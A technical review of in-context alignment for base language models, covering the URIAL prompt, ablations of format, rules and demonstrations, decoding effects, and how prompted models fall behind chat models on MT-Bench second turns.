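# Evaluating in-context alignment of language models across multi-turn dialogue and varied instruction types

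## What in-context alignment is, and what the first single-turn tests showed

In-context alignment is a way of getting a large language model to behave like a helpful assistant by putting text in its prompt, without changing the model itself. The text may be a set of rules, a few sample questions with good answers, or both. The usual alternative is further training, which alters the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI reported that a few pages of prompt could make a model with no assistant training perform nearly as well as the assistants of the day. Each of their tests asked the model one question and scored its answer. These tests hardly examined whether the guidance still holds in the fifth exchange of a conversation, or when the user wants something quite unlike the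 samples.

### Base models, fine-tuning and prompts

Developers first train a language model to continue text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model with only this training is called a base model, and nothing in the training marks a question as something to answer. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) explains that questions on web pages often appear in lists of related questions without replies, so a model that continues the text may just produce more questions.

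A base model given only the question "What breed dog is the smallest?" might go on to ask about the largest breed. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the typical failures: the model repeats the question, invents more questions, adds background nobody requested, or answers in a form people dislike. But when the prompt also included the opening of a reply, "Thank you for asking! The", base models continued fluently to the answer, the Chihuahua. They already had the knowledge and needed only a few words of suitable text to produce it. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for the 7-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama-2. The bare question produced repetitive, meaningless text, but adding markers to show where the user's words end and the reply begins was enough to get a sensible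 answer.

Developers normally fix the problem by fine-tuning. They train the base model further on pairs of instructions and good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and often then on people's preferences between responses (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The result is called a fine-tuned model, or a chat model if the developer releases it as an assistant.

Aligning a model through its prompt alone relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. A demonstration is a sample question and answer in the prompt. A system prompt is a set of instructions at the top, meant to apply to everything after them. A prompted base model is a base model guided only by its prompt.

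Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already steered a base model with a long prompt meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. They described how this differs from fine-tuning in terms of probability, where X is text the model might produce and C is the prompt. Fine-tuning on C changes P(X), the model's general expectations about text, and moves them towards the distribution of the prompt. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and uses P(X | C), the probability of a text given that C came before it. They also noted a drawback of prompting: the prompt takes up room in the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can read at once. In a conversation, the user's messages and the model's replies go into the same window, so C keeps growing and the original guidance becomes a smaller part of it.

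### Han's retrieved demonstrations

Han tested whether a base model could chat without fine-tuning, selecting demonstrations separately for each question. The pool held 9,716 opening prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, each paired with a reply from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Han replaced the original replies to make the style more consistent and to weaken the multi-turn patterns in the data, so this first experiment deliberately left out multi-turn conversation.

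When a test question p arrives, a retrieval program R searches the pool D for the prompts most similar to it and returns them with their replies. The model with weights θ then writes its response r after reading the retrieved pairs and the question:

$$r \sim \pi_\theta(R(p; D),\, p)$$

Han allowed 3,000 tokens for demonstrations, skipped any longer than 500 tokens, and put the most relevant ones last, nearest the question. On average, 9.4 demonstrations fit within the limit.

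The test set was 300 prompts, mostly creative writing, open-ended questions and brainstorming, with five sampled responses to each. GPT-4 compared every response with one from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model fine-tuned with human feedback. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model won 11.4% of these comparisons with no demonstrations and 78.4% with retrieved demonstrations. Two fine-tuned models of the same size won 76.9% (Guanaco, trained on about 9,000 examples) and 84.1% (Meta's chat model).

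The win rate depends a good deal on the opponent. Against the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, the same prompted base model won only 16.3% of comparisons and tied 21.7%. The 78.4% figure therefore shows little more than that GPT-4 rated the model's responses above text-davinci-003's on most of these prompts.

When Han repeated the run with demonstrations picked at random from the pool instead of carefully matched to the question, the win rate fell to 62.9%. Relevance helps, but roughly three quarters of the improvement over the bare model came from having any decent question-and-answer pairs in the prompt. This raises the question of whether one carefully written, fixed set could work for every question.

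Han also observed that the prompted model, when asked to insult the user with swear words, sometimes declined politely and sometimes complied. The two most similar prompts in the pool asked for a dirty joke and a curse, and both were paired with refusals from ChatGPT. The next three were harmless and were paired with ordinary answers. Han conjectured that the model behaved inconsistently because its demonstrations were inconsistent. A model guided by imitation is only as consistent as the text it imitates, which in a long conversation includes its own earlier replies. Han listed multi-turn dialogue among the open questions.

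### The URIAL prompt

Lin and colleagues wrote one fixed set of examples and named the method URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment". It became the standard method in this line of research. The same 1,011 tokens, about 670 words, go in front of every question, so a server can save computation by processing them once and reusing the result.

The prompt opens with rules adapted from the system prompt of Llama-2's chat version. They first describe the layout, which is a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, with the human's words under a "Query" heading and the assistant's under "Answer". They then describe the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, with well-structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone. Under these rules, it produces nothing fake, harmful, unethical or illegal, "even if it may be helpful", and it may decline some controversial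 topics.

Three demonstrations come next. In the first, a user asks, "What is the best way to torture a friend who stole my money?" The assistant greets the user, sympathises, declines, and suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft. In the second, a user poses as a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the assistant gives six lawful techniques and warns against coercion. In the third, a user asks for common types of renewable energy.

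The renewable-energy answer shows what "restyled" means. A plain demonstration, common in instruction datasets at the time, would be just a list: solar, wind, hydropower, geothermal, biomass. URIAL's version opens with a greeting, restates the question, gives each source a numbered entry with a label and an explanation, and closes with a summary and an offer of further help. Lin and colleagues chose this format because ChatGPT and similar assistants often answered that way. They presumed this was because human raters had rewarded it. The refusal also has a greeting and a friendly close, but no list.

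Later experiments that examine the prompt's parts separately suggest that the demonstrations account for most of its effect and the rules for little. The Allen Institute (AI2) now offers a variant without the refusal example for users who care more about helpfulness than safety. Each demonstration begins with a greeting and ends after one exchange, and neither the demonstrations nor the rules contain a follow-up question.

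### How Lin and colleagues tested it

The test set, just-eval-instruct, contains 1,000 prompts from existing collections. Of these, 800 are general requests: 420 from AlpacaEval, about 300 from the test set Han used, and about 80 from MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. The other 200 are requests that a safe assistant should turn down or redirect.

Two language models served as LLM judges, scoring the replies of the models being tested. GPT-4 rated replies to the general prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and gave a short reason for each score. ChatGPT rated replies to the harmful requests on safety alone, using the same scale. The averages below therefore combine six qualities, though no reply was scored on all six.

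| Base model | Bare template | Plain demonstrations | Retrieved demonstrations | URIAL | Developer's chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 3.18 | 3.72 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B (compressed) | 3.33 | – | – | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL scored slightly lower than fine-tuning on the weakest base model and higher on the two stronger ones. GPT-4 scored about 4.8. People also compared 100 pairs of replies from prompted and fine-tuned Mistral. They preferred the prompted version in 20.0% of cases and the fine-tuned version in 8.9%, and called the rest ties. People agreed with the judge's pairwise preferences 87.8% of the time.

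The averages need to be read with some caution. For Llama-2 7B, more than half of URIAL's lead over retrieved demonstrations comes from the safety score, which rises from 2.17 to 4.29, and URIAL's first demonstration shows how to refuse a request. The judge's criteria also overlap heavily with the prompt's rules. The prompt calls for well-structured, detailed and engaging answers, and the judge scores clarity (defined partly as being well structured), depth and engagement. This overlap isn't unfair, since people do like such answers and the chat models ran with their developers' recommended system prompts, but it means the test favored the kind of answer URIAL's prompt was written to produce.

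Lin and colleagues concluded that, given a strong base model, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF "may not be as crucial for alignment as previously believed". They limited the claim to the scenarios their evaluation covered and said coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need fine-tuning.

### The hypothesis behind it

The conclusion draws on *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. To explain this result, they proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people. On this view, fine-tuning mostly changes style. If that is right, a prompt that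 shows the style might work as well as fine-tuning.

For more direct evidence, Lin and colleagues had a chat model answer a question, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and partial answer and recorded how highly it ranked the chat model's token. Over 1,000 examples comparing Llama-2 7B with its chat version, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The disagreements clustered on words like "Thank", "However" and "Remember" and on the language of refusal, and became less frequent as the answer went on. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) reports a related finding, that a model does not always need the demonstrations in view throughout a reply.

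These figures are striking, but the procedure favors the base model, which at every position continues an answer that the chat model has written so far. Agreement on the next word therefore doesn't show that the base model would have begun the answer the same way, and the first few tokens can determine whether the reply is a refusal, a recipe or another question. In a conversation, the base model has to begin a new reply at every turn.

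Later work supports a narrower form of the hypothesis. In support of it, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put a chat model's answers into a base model's prompt as demonstrations in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, and the base model's replies came to resemble the chat model's closely. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) objected in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that the early experiments had mostly tested chatbot-style tasks, which need "mostly cosmetic changes" in how a model responds. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate out the superficial part and found that it accounts for much of alignment, especially in safety and avoiding toxic language, but not all of it.

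Some of this dispute was about words, since nobody had said exactly what "superficial" meant. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition. They measure how much information someone must add to a model θ before it reaches a performance level δ on a task T, and they count that information as the length of the shortest program P that does it:

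$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Prompts, sets of fine-tuning examples, and files of weight changes are all such programs. Under the hypothesis, a short program is enough for many hard tasks once the model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the measured lengths are upper bounds.

They found support for the idea. Adding about half a kilobyte of information raised one 32-billion-parameter base model to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics, where the base models they tried had scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. But prompts, including URIAL, were among the shortest additions and brought modest gains. On IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether instructions were followed, the base models needed a little over a megabyte of added information to reach their best scores,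 far more than URIAL's 670 words. So a prompt can move a base model only part of the way towards following instructions.

Han's and Lin's figures are now dated. They cover Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, judged by the 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and don't show how a current model would score. URIAL has lasted as a baseline, and so has the question of what a prompt can and cannot do.

### What a single question cannot show

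The judge in just-eval-instruct rates one output for one query, so a model could score 5 on every criterion and still lose track of the conversation at the next message.

Lin and colleagues asked whether URIAL can handle multi-turn conversations and answered that it can, because one can append the conversation so far to the prompt as further examples. Their evidence was a single conversation with Llama-2 7B, in which the user asks for a Bloody Mary recipe, asks for a more unusual version, thanks the model, and then asks for a name for the drink. The replies are on topic, and the model evidently keeps track of the subject, though the names it suggests for the new drink include "The Bloody Mary". Three of the four replies also begin with "Hello!", as one would expect from a model imitating demonstrations that all open with a greeting.

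Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, noted that only 8% of the test prompts came from MT-Bench and that nobody had measured URIAL's conversational ability. When they and AI2 measured second turns, the scores fell. Huang and colleagues objected more broadly that earlier studies had tested only open-domain questions in a single turn.

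A wider test must first check whether guidance carries into later turns. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Suppose a user asks at the start for answers under 60 words. The first reply shows whether the model understood, but checking whether the instruction still has any effect requires a later reply, such as the sixth or tenth, after the conversation has moved on to other topics. This instruction is a constraint, meaning a requirement on the form or style of replies that is clearly either met or not.

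A model must also keep up when users add or withdraw constraints. If a user who set a word limit later adds "no bullet points", two constraints are in force. Persistence is the share of constraints in force that a reply satisfies, so a reply that keeps to the limit but uses bullets scores one half. Relapse is when a model goes on obeying a constraint after the user has withdrawn or replaced it. If the user drops the word limit, relapse can be hard to detect, because a 50-word answer is still acceptable. Replacing the limit with a demand for at least 200 words gives a cleaner test, because no reply can satisfy both rules.

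Some requests are also unlike the demonstrations. URIAL's samples teach the model to answer with a friendly numbered list and a summary at the end. That format suits a question about renewable energy but is wrong for a request for a single sentence, a call to a software tool in a fixed format, or an answer in Turkish. Zhao and colleagues suspect that prompted base models overfit to the style of their demonstrations, and a test made up mostly of requests that suit that style would reveal little of this overfitting.

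Testing any of this takes more than a list of questions. Researchers need a way to produce the user's side of the conversation, and they often use a simulated user, which is a script or another language model. They must also decide whether the conversation history contains the model's own earlier replies or fixed ones written beforehand. If it contains the model's own replies, its mistakes stay in the context and may lead to similar ones. A fixed history gives every model identical text, but it doesn't test how a model handles what it said earlier. The scoring method depends on the instruction. A programmatic checker, a short program, can count words or look for bullets, but an instruction like "stay sympathetic" needs a person or an LLM judge with a rubric, a written criterion such as a yes-or-no question about the reply.

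The same questions arise for chat models. A company that builds a service on one typically puts its rules in a system prompt and expects them to hold throughout the conversation, and users add rules of their own. This is also in-context alignment, because the prompt steers the model without changing its weights. But a chat model has already been trained to follow instructions, whereas a base model only continues a pattern. Training can also include practice in conversation. Zhou and colleagues found that adding 30 hand-written dialogues to their 1,000 training examples dramatically improved their fine-tuned model's handling of several turns. So a prompted base model may fail at the second turn simply because its prompt lacks a two-turn demonstration, but a chat model that drops a rule at the tenth turn needs a different explanation.

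## Experiments that remove or replace parts of the prompt

Researchers have removed parts of the URIAL prompt one at a time (an ablation) or replaced them to find out whether its layout, rules or demonstrations account for its good scores. The scores below are for single replies or the first reply in a conversation, and are from prompted base models unless a fine-tuned model is named.

### Format, rules and demonstrations

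Huang and colleagues split the URIAL prompt into three parts, which are the format (the marks that separate the user's words from the model's), the system prompt and the demonstrations. Including or omitting each part gives eight prompts. They tested these on the base Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests from just-eval-instruct. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 on the same six qualities as before.

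| Format | System prompt | Demonstrations | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |
| yes | no | yes | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 |
| no | yes | yes | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.77 |
| no | no | yes | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| yes | yes | no | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| no | yes | no | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| yes | no | no | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| no | no | no | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |

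Demonstrations matter far more than the other two parts of the prompt. The lowest score with demonstrations (4.19, on the smallest model) is higher than the best score without them (3.81, on the largest). Adding both other parts to the demonstrations raises the score by only 0.10 at 70B, and at 7B the complete prompt scores lowest of the four that contain demonstrations.

Most of the prompts in the "no format" rows still put the plain labels "Query:" and "Answer:" around the text and drop only the Markdown symbols. The model gets a bare question only in the last row. So the top half of the table compares two ways of marking who is speaking, and doesn't show that a model can do without any marking.

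With rules alone, the 70B model scored 1.74, lower than with no prompt, and its replies averaged only eight words. Huang and colleagues found that in 161 of 200 cases the model wrote "Query:" again instead of answering. Their procedure cut each output where a new query began, so the judge scored an empty reply in those cases. The rules open by announcing a list of conversations, and another query is a reasonable way to continue that list. But the same prompt worked on the two smaller models, and adding the Markdown symbols raised the 70B model's score to 3.81. The low score therefore measures how often the model failed to begin an answer and is little evidence of how good its answers were.

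The averages also don't show that the rules made the smaller models safer but less helpful. With demonstrations and plain labels, adding the rules raised the 7B model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered its helpfulness score from 4.36 to 4.25. The 13B model's scores moved in the same directions, but by less. The 70B model already scored 4.99 on safety without the rules.

Huang and colleagues then kept all three parts and changed their content. Changing the format or system prompt changed the average score by at most 0.08 at any model size. Replacing the answers to URIAL's three questions with ones written by GPT-4 changed it by up to 0.47 at 7B, 0.18 at 13B and 0.07 at 70B. On the smaller models, the drop was mainly in safety scores. URIAL's reply to the question about torturing a friend includes the sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request." GPT-4's reply discouraged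 revenge and offered advice, but never plainly refused. Inserting URIAL's sentence into GPT-4's reply recovered about a quarter of the lost safety score at 7B and nearly half at 13B.

*RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) changed the style of demonstrations more systematically. GPT-4o rewrote the answers in 20 ordinary demonstrations, and the researchers measured how much each one, used alone, raised a base model's scores. The original answers added 0.18 on average across the six qualities. Longer and friendlier versions, with an introduction, numbered steps and a summary, added 1.02. GPT-4o was also the judge, so part of that gain may come from a bias toward its own style. Rewriting refusals in the same style did not raise the average (0.71, against 0.74 for the originals).

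### Decoding settings

A decoding procedure turns a model's next-token probabilities into text. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The top-p setting limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose combined probabilities reach p. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely.

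Lin and colleagues used temperature 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15 but, as Zhao and colleagues point out, never explicitly discussed these settings. Zhao and colleagues varied the settings on Mistral 7B (version 0.2) and scored first replies on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10. Under Lin's settings, the base model scored 6.61 with no demonstrations and 7.00 with URIAL. Its score depended heavily on the temperature without URIAL but stayed about the same under nearly every setting with it. The settings hardly affected the fine-tuned version's score. Researchers who don't control for decoding settings could therefore attribute to the prompt an improvement that came from the decoding.

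This is hard to reconcile with the bottom row of Huang's table, where unprompted Llama-2 models score about 2 out of 5. Possible reasons are that those models are older, half of the requests were harmful, and Huang and colleagues mention greedy decoding (always choosing the top token) but no repetition penalty. The benchmark also matters. Good decoding gives the base model a respectable score on MT-Bench, but it doesn't replace the prompt on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to GPT-4-Turbo's, with a correction for length. Zhao and colleagues' unprompted Mistral won 2.92% of those comparisons, against 8.22% with URIAL.

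How much can decoding do by itself? Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, multiplied a base model's probability for each next word w, given the text x so far, by a second probability from three hand-written rules, and rescaled the result by Z so that it sums to one:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

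One rule steadily raises the probability of ending the reply as it gets longer. Another changes the probability of 15 tokens throughout the reply. For instance, it makes "I" and "should" less likely, because base models often used such words to begin mistaken refusals. The third penalises repetition. With these rules, Llama-2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons against a fine-tuned version of itself, up from 2.4%. Removing any one rule cut the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. A good part of what looks like inability to follow instructions is rambling and looping, which a few lines of code can reduce.

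### Answers matched to the wrong questions

Earlier researchers had found that demonstrations with random labels work almost as well as ones with correct labels on classification tasks. Zhao and colleagues checked whether this holds for open-ended requests. They used a version of URIAL without a refusal, whose demonstrations covered renewable energy, a word problem and deep-frying a turkey, and a longer prompt with three more demonstrations.

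| Demonstrations in the prompt | Mistral 7B, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral 7B, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Answers shifted to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers, same kind of task | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers, other kinds of task | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
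| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

(The unprompted Mistral scores 6.52 here and 6.61 above, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.)

Demonstrations that pair questions with mismatched answers do worse than no demonstrations in nearly every case, and with six demonstrations two scores come close to the minimum of 1. These demonstrations give the model a pattern to continue in which replies have nothing to do with the questions. Random answers from the same kind of task do less harm, at least with three demonstrations, presumably because their style still fits.

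In the answers-only row, deleting the questions from three demonstrations barely lowers the score. Hewitt and colleagues found something similar in training. Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on 1,030 answers without their questions won 43.3% of comparisons against a model trained on the full pairs, where 50% would mean equal quality. Both results fit the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. With six demonstrations, however, the correct question-answer pairs score higher than the answers alone, by 0.83 on Llama-3.1-8B.

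Zhao and colleagues found that the URIAL prompt didn't help a model that was already fine-tuned. Mistral's instruct version scored 7.92 without the prompt and 7.58 with it. When they kept the prompt's example questions but removed the answers, it scored 4.29, because it sometimes tried to answer all the questions.

### How demonstrations act on the model

*Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, traces where in the text the demonstrations have their effect. They took 100 questions with answers and recorded Llama-2 7B's next-token probabilities at every position, with and without demonstrations in the prompt. They compared the two sets of probabilities, P and Q, by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree:

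$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

As a control, they also compared two prompts with different demonstrations. The probabilities at the start of the user's question shifted both in this comparison and in the one between prompts with and without demonstrations, so any change of context produces that shift. Only the comparison with and without demonstrations showed a large divergence at the separator tokens between question and reply and in the first tokens of the reply. This divergence mostly faded later in the reply.

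Zhao and colleagues saw the same fading with Mistral on 25 sample answers. After fine-tuning on only three examples, by contrast, the model's probabilities differed from the base model's throughout. Both studies share a weakness with Lin's token-by-token comparison, because the model was given an answer that had already been written.

Liu and colleagues also ran a more direct test in which the model wrote its own reply. They kept the demonstrations in the prompt for the first ten tokens, then deleted them and let the model finish. On AlpacaEval, against text-davinci-003, Llama-2 7B won 24.65% of comparisons without demonstrations, 42.47% with them throughout, and 42.13% with them for only the first ten tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model and Mistral gave similar results. But the 13B model's score for depth on just-eval-instruct fell from 4.37 to 3.60. Lists were also an exception, because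 the divergence rose again at the start of each new item, as if each item were a new reply.

Their full method, progressive in-context alignment, also saves the model's internal activations at the separator tokens while the demonstrations are present, and restores them after deleting the demonstrations. This raised the 7B model's win rate on AlpacaEval to 45.90%, above ordinary prompting, and ran about five times as fast. But Liu and colleagues chose how many layers to restore using that same AlpacaEval win rate, so the extra three points are less secure than the finding about the first ten tokens.

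### More demonstrations

Lin and colleagues found that three demonstrations worked better than eight. Zhao and colleagues tried up to 50 on Mistral and 250 on Llama-3.1-8B, drawing them at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers written by GPT-4-Turbo. First-reply scores rose until about 20 demonstrations and showed no clear gain beyond 30. On Llama, they fell slightly beyond 100 demonstrations. Scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 levelled off sooner. Mistral scored 2.92% with no demonstrations, 11.98% with one and 14.86% with ten, then stayed between 12% and 14%.

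The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than URIAL's careful wording. Three random SkillMix demonstrations matched URIAL on Mistral and beat it on Llama, while three from an older and weaker dataset did worse than URIAL on both. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) also reports that using more than three demonstrations improved results in English, and that 12 worked best for both models tested. One of the two, EuroLLM, broke down on most measures with 24 demonstrations, probably because its context window holds only 4,096 tokens. The best number of demonstrations varied with the model, its size and the language.

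### Searching for the best demonstrations

Adding random demonstrations soon stopped helping, so Zhao and colleagues searched for good ones. They added each of 100 SkillMix examples to URIAL as a fourth demonstration, ran the resulting 100 prompts on MT-Bench, and kept the example with the highest first-reply score. They then looked for a fifth and a sixth in the same way, among candidates that had scored well enough. GPT-4-Turbo scored the replies during the search, and GPT-4 scored the replies from the final prompts.

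| Prompt | Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 7.00 | 8.22% | 6.95 | 7.28% |
| One added | 7.52 | 7.53% | 7.61 | 8.61% |
| Two added | 7.47 | 7.78% | 7.77 | 8.16% |
| Three added | 7.43 | 8.55% | 7.81 | 8.19% |

On Llama, the MT-Bench score rises at every step, from 6.95 to 7.81. The AlpacaEval score, which the search did not use, rises with the first addition and then falls. On Mistral, the first two additions lower the AlpacaEval score.

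This is expected when a prompt is chosen using the test questions. Each measured score is the prompt's real quality plus some luck with those questions, so picking the highest of 100 scores favors lucky prompts. If all 100 prompts were equally good, the winner would score about 2.5 standard deviations above its true level on average. Changing the judge for the final scoring removes the luck that came from the first judge, but the luck from the questions remains because they are the same.

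The gain isn't all luck, since most of the 100 candidates improved on URIAL when added as a fourth demonstration, and on Llama all three searched prompts also beat URIAL on AlpacaEval. But the search looks less valuable because, in the same paper, prompts with three randomly chosen SkillMix demonstrations had win rates of 12.50% on Mistral and 11.56% on Llama, higher than any prompt in the table. A set of demonstrations found by searching on Mistral also sometimes helped and sometimes hurt two other base models.

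### Controls for a fair test

A claim about a prompt's effect requires a comparison with the unprompted base model in the same template, because the unprompted model's score can range from very poor to nearly as good as the prompted model's. Hewitt and colleagues warn that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, so a "base" model may already have been trained on some of it. Comparisons with fine-tuned models are harder still because the two kinds of model usually run in different formats. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) addresses this by testing both kinds in both plain text and the chat template, which separates the effect of training from that of format.

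Decoding settings have to be identical too. Even then, a single setting can favor one side of the comparison because base models are much more sensitive to decoding, so it is safer to report results for several settings, as Zhao and colleagues did.

The prompt should be chosen on data that the final test does not use. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) indicates how much selecting on extra held-out examples can raise scores, since prompts selected without them scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt picked with them. A separate set must also be large enough, because a small set mostly ranks prompts by noise when many are about equally good, as *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) explains. For cases where only the selection score is available, *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) proposes comparing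 the best of many prompts with the best of equally many random guessers.

Hua and colleagues chose their restyled demonstrations using 50 items from just-eval-instruct and tested them on the other items. Their best mixed set scored 4.16 against URIAL's 4.15 on Llama-2 7B, 4.60 against 4.50 on Mistral 7B, and 3.48 against 3.51 on OLMo 7B.

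## Prompted and fine-tuned models compared on a second turn

Those experiments scored answers to single questions or the first reply in a conversation. On the second reply, prompted base models fall further behind fine-tuned ones, partly because of the demonstrations that improve the first reply. Nearly all the evidence comes from one benchmark, MT-Bench.

### How MT-Bench works

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote 80 short conversations, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each conversation has two fixed user messages. In one writing conversation, the user first asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then says, "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." To comply,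 the model has to refer back to its own post, keep the content and apply the new rule.

In one mathematics item, the model must find f(2) for the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, then find the x that makes f(x) equal to zero. Since f(2) is zero and 2 is the only real solution, a model that gets the first question right already has the answer to the second. MT-Bench uses each model's own history, so a wrong value for f(2) stays in the context and can lower the model's score on both turns.

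GPT-4, the judge, writes a short explanation and then rates the reply from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. For questions with a definite answer, the judge can also get a reference solution. For the second turn, it reads the whole conversation and is told to focus on the second answer. Zheng and colleagues first tried putting the two turns in separate prompts, but the judge then had trouble locating the earlier reply.

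The judge seems about as reliable on second replies as on first ones. Zheng and colleagues converted its ratings into preferences between pairs of models. Leaving out ties, these preferences matched human experts' choices 85% of the time on the first turn and 84% on the second. The experts agreed with each other 81% and 82% of the time.

Their paper also shows how a bare base model can fail at a follow-up. After a multiple-choice question about the Federal Reserve buying bonds, the user asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. The base model, LLaMA-13B, gives three variations on "increasing the money supply", which was its answer to the first question.

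### Prompted base models and their chat versions

Zhao and colleagues compared nine base models, prompted with URIAL, to chat models from the same developers. Each cell below gives the first-turn score, then the second-turn score. The shortfall is the chat model's score minus the prompted base model's.

| Base model | With URIAL | Chat version | Shortfall, first turn | Shortfall, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
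| Llama-2-7B | 5.75, 3.91 | 7.14, 5.91 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61, 6.61 | 7.37, 7.03 | −0.24 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84, 4.65 | 8.29, 7.42 | 1.45 | 2.77 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71, 5.09 | 8.96, 8.51 | 1.25 | 3.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95, 5.31 | 8.27, 7.73 | 1.32 | 2.42 |
| Mistral 7B (version 0.1) | 7.49, 5.86 | 7.31, 6.39 | −0.18 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B (version 0.2) | 6.99, 5.55 | 8.06, 7.21 | 1.07 | 1.66 |
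| Mixtral 8x22B (compressed) | 8.28, 7.14 | 8.78, 8.25 | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96, 5.04 | 8.96, 9.03 | 1.00 | 3.99 |

Every model except GPT-4 scores lower on the second turn than on the first. The prompted base models lose between 1.0 and 2.9 points, while the other chat models lose between 0.3 and 1.2. In all nine pairs, the prompted model trails the chat model by more on the second turn than on the first. Most of the prompted scores come from AI2, which ran URIAL on 11 base models.

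A stronger base model doesn't reliably score higher. Llama-3-70B is more capable than Llama-2-70B, yet its second-turn score with URIAL is 1.5 points lower. Averaged over both turns, GPT-4-Base scores far above Llama-2-7B in coding, mathematics, reasoning and extraction, but below it in the other four categories. In the humanities, it scores 5.93 and Llama-2-7B scores 8.08. GPT-4-Base surely knows more history and economics than a 7-billion-parameter model, so something about the way it replied must have lowered its score.

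### How single-turn demonstrations affect the second reply

Zhao and colleagues tried every subset of URIAL's three demonstrations on Mistral 7B (version 0.2), with and without the rules. As they added demonstrations, the first-turn score rose and the second-turn score fell. The rules made no clear difference to either.

With only three demonstrations, second-turn scores change little. URIAL lowered Mistral's score from 5.68 with no prompt to 5.55 and raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 5.17 to 5.31. Longer prompts were more clearly harmful. When Zhao and colleagues filled the context with dozens of single-turn SkillMix examples, second-turn scores kept falling and ended up below those of the unprompted base models.

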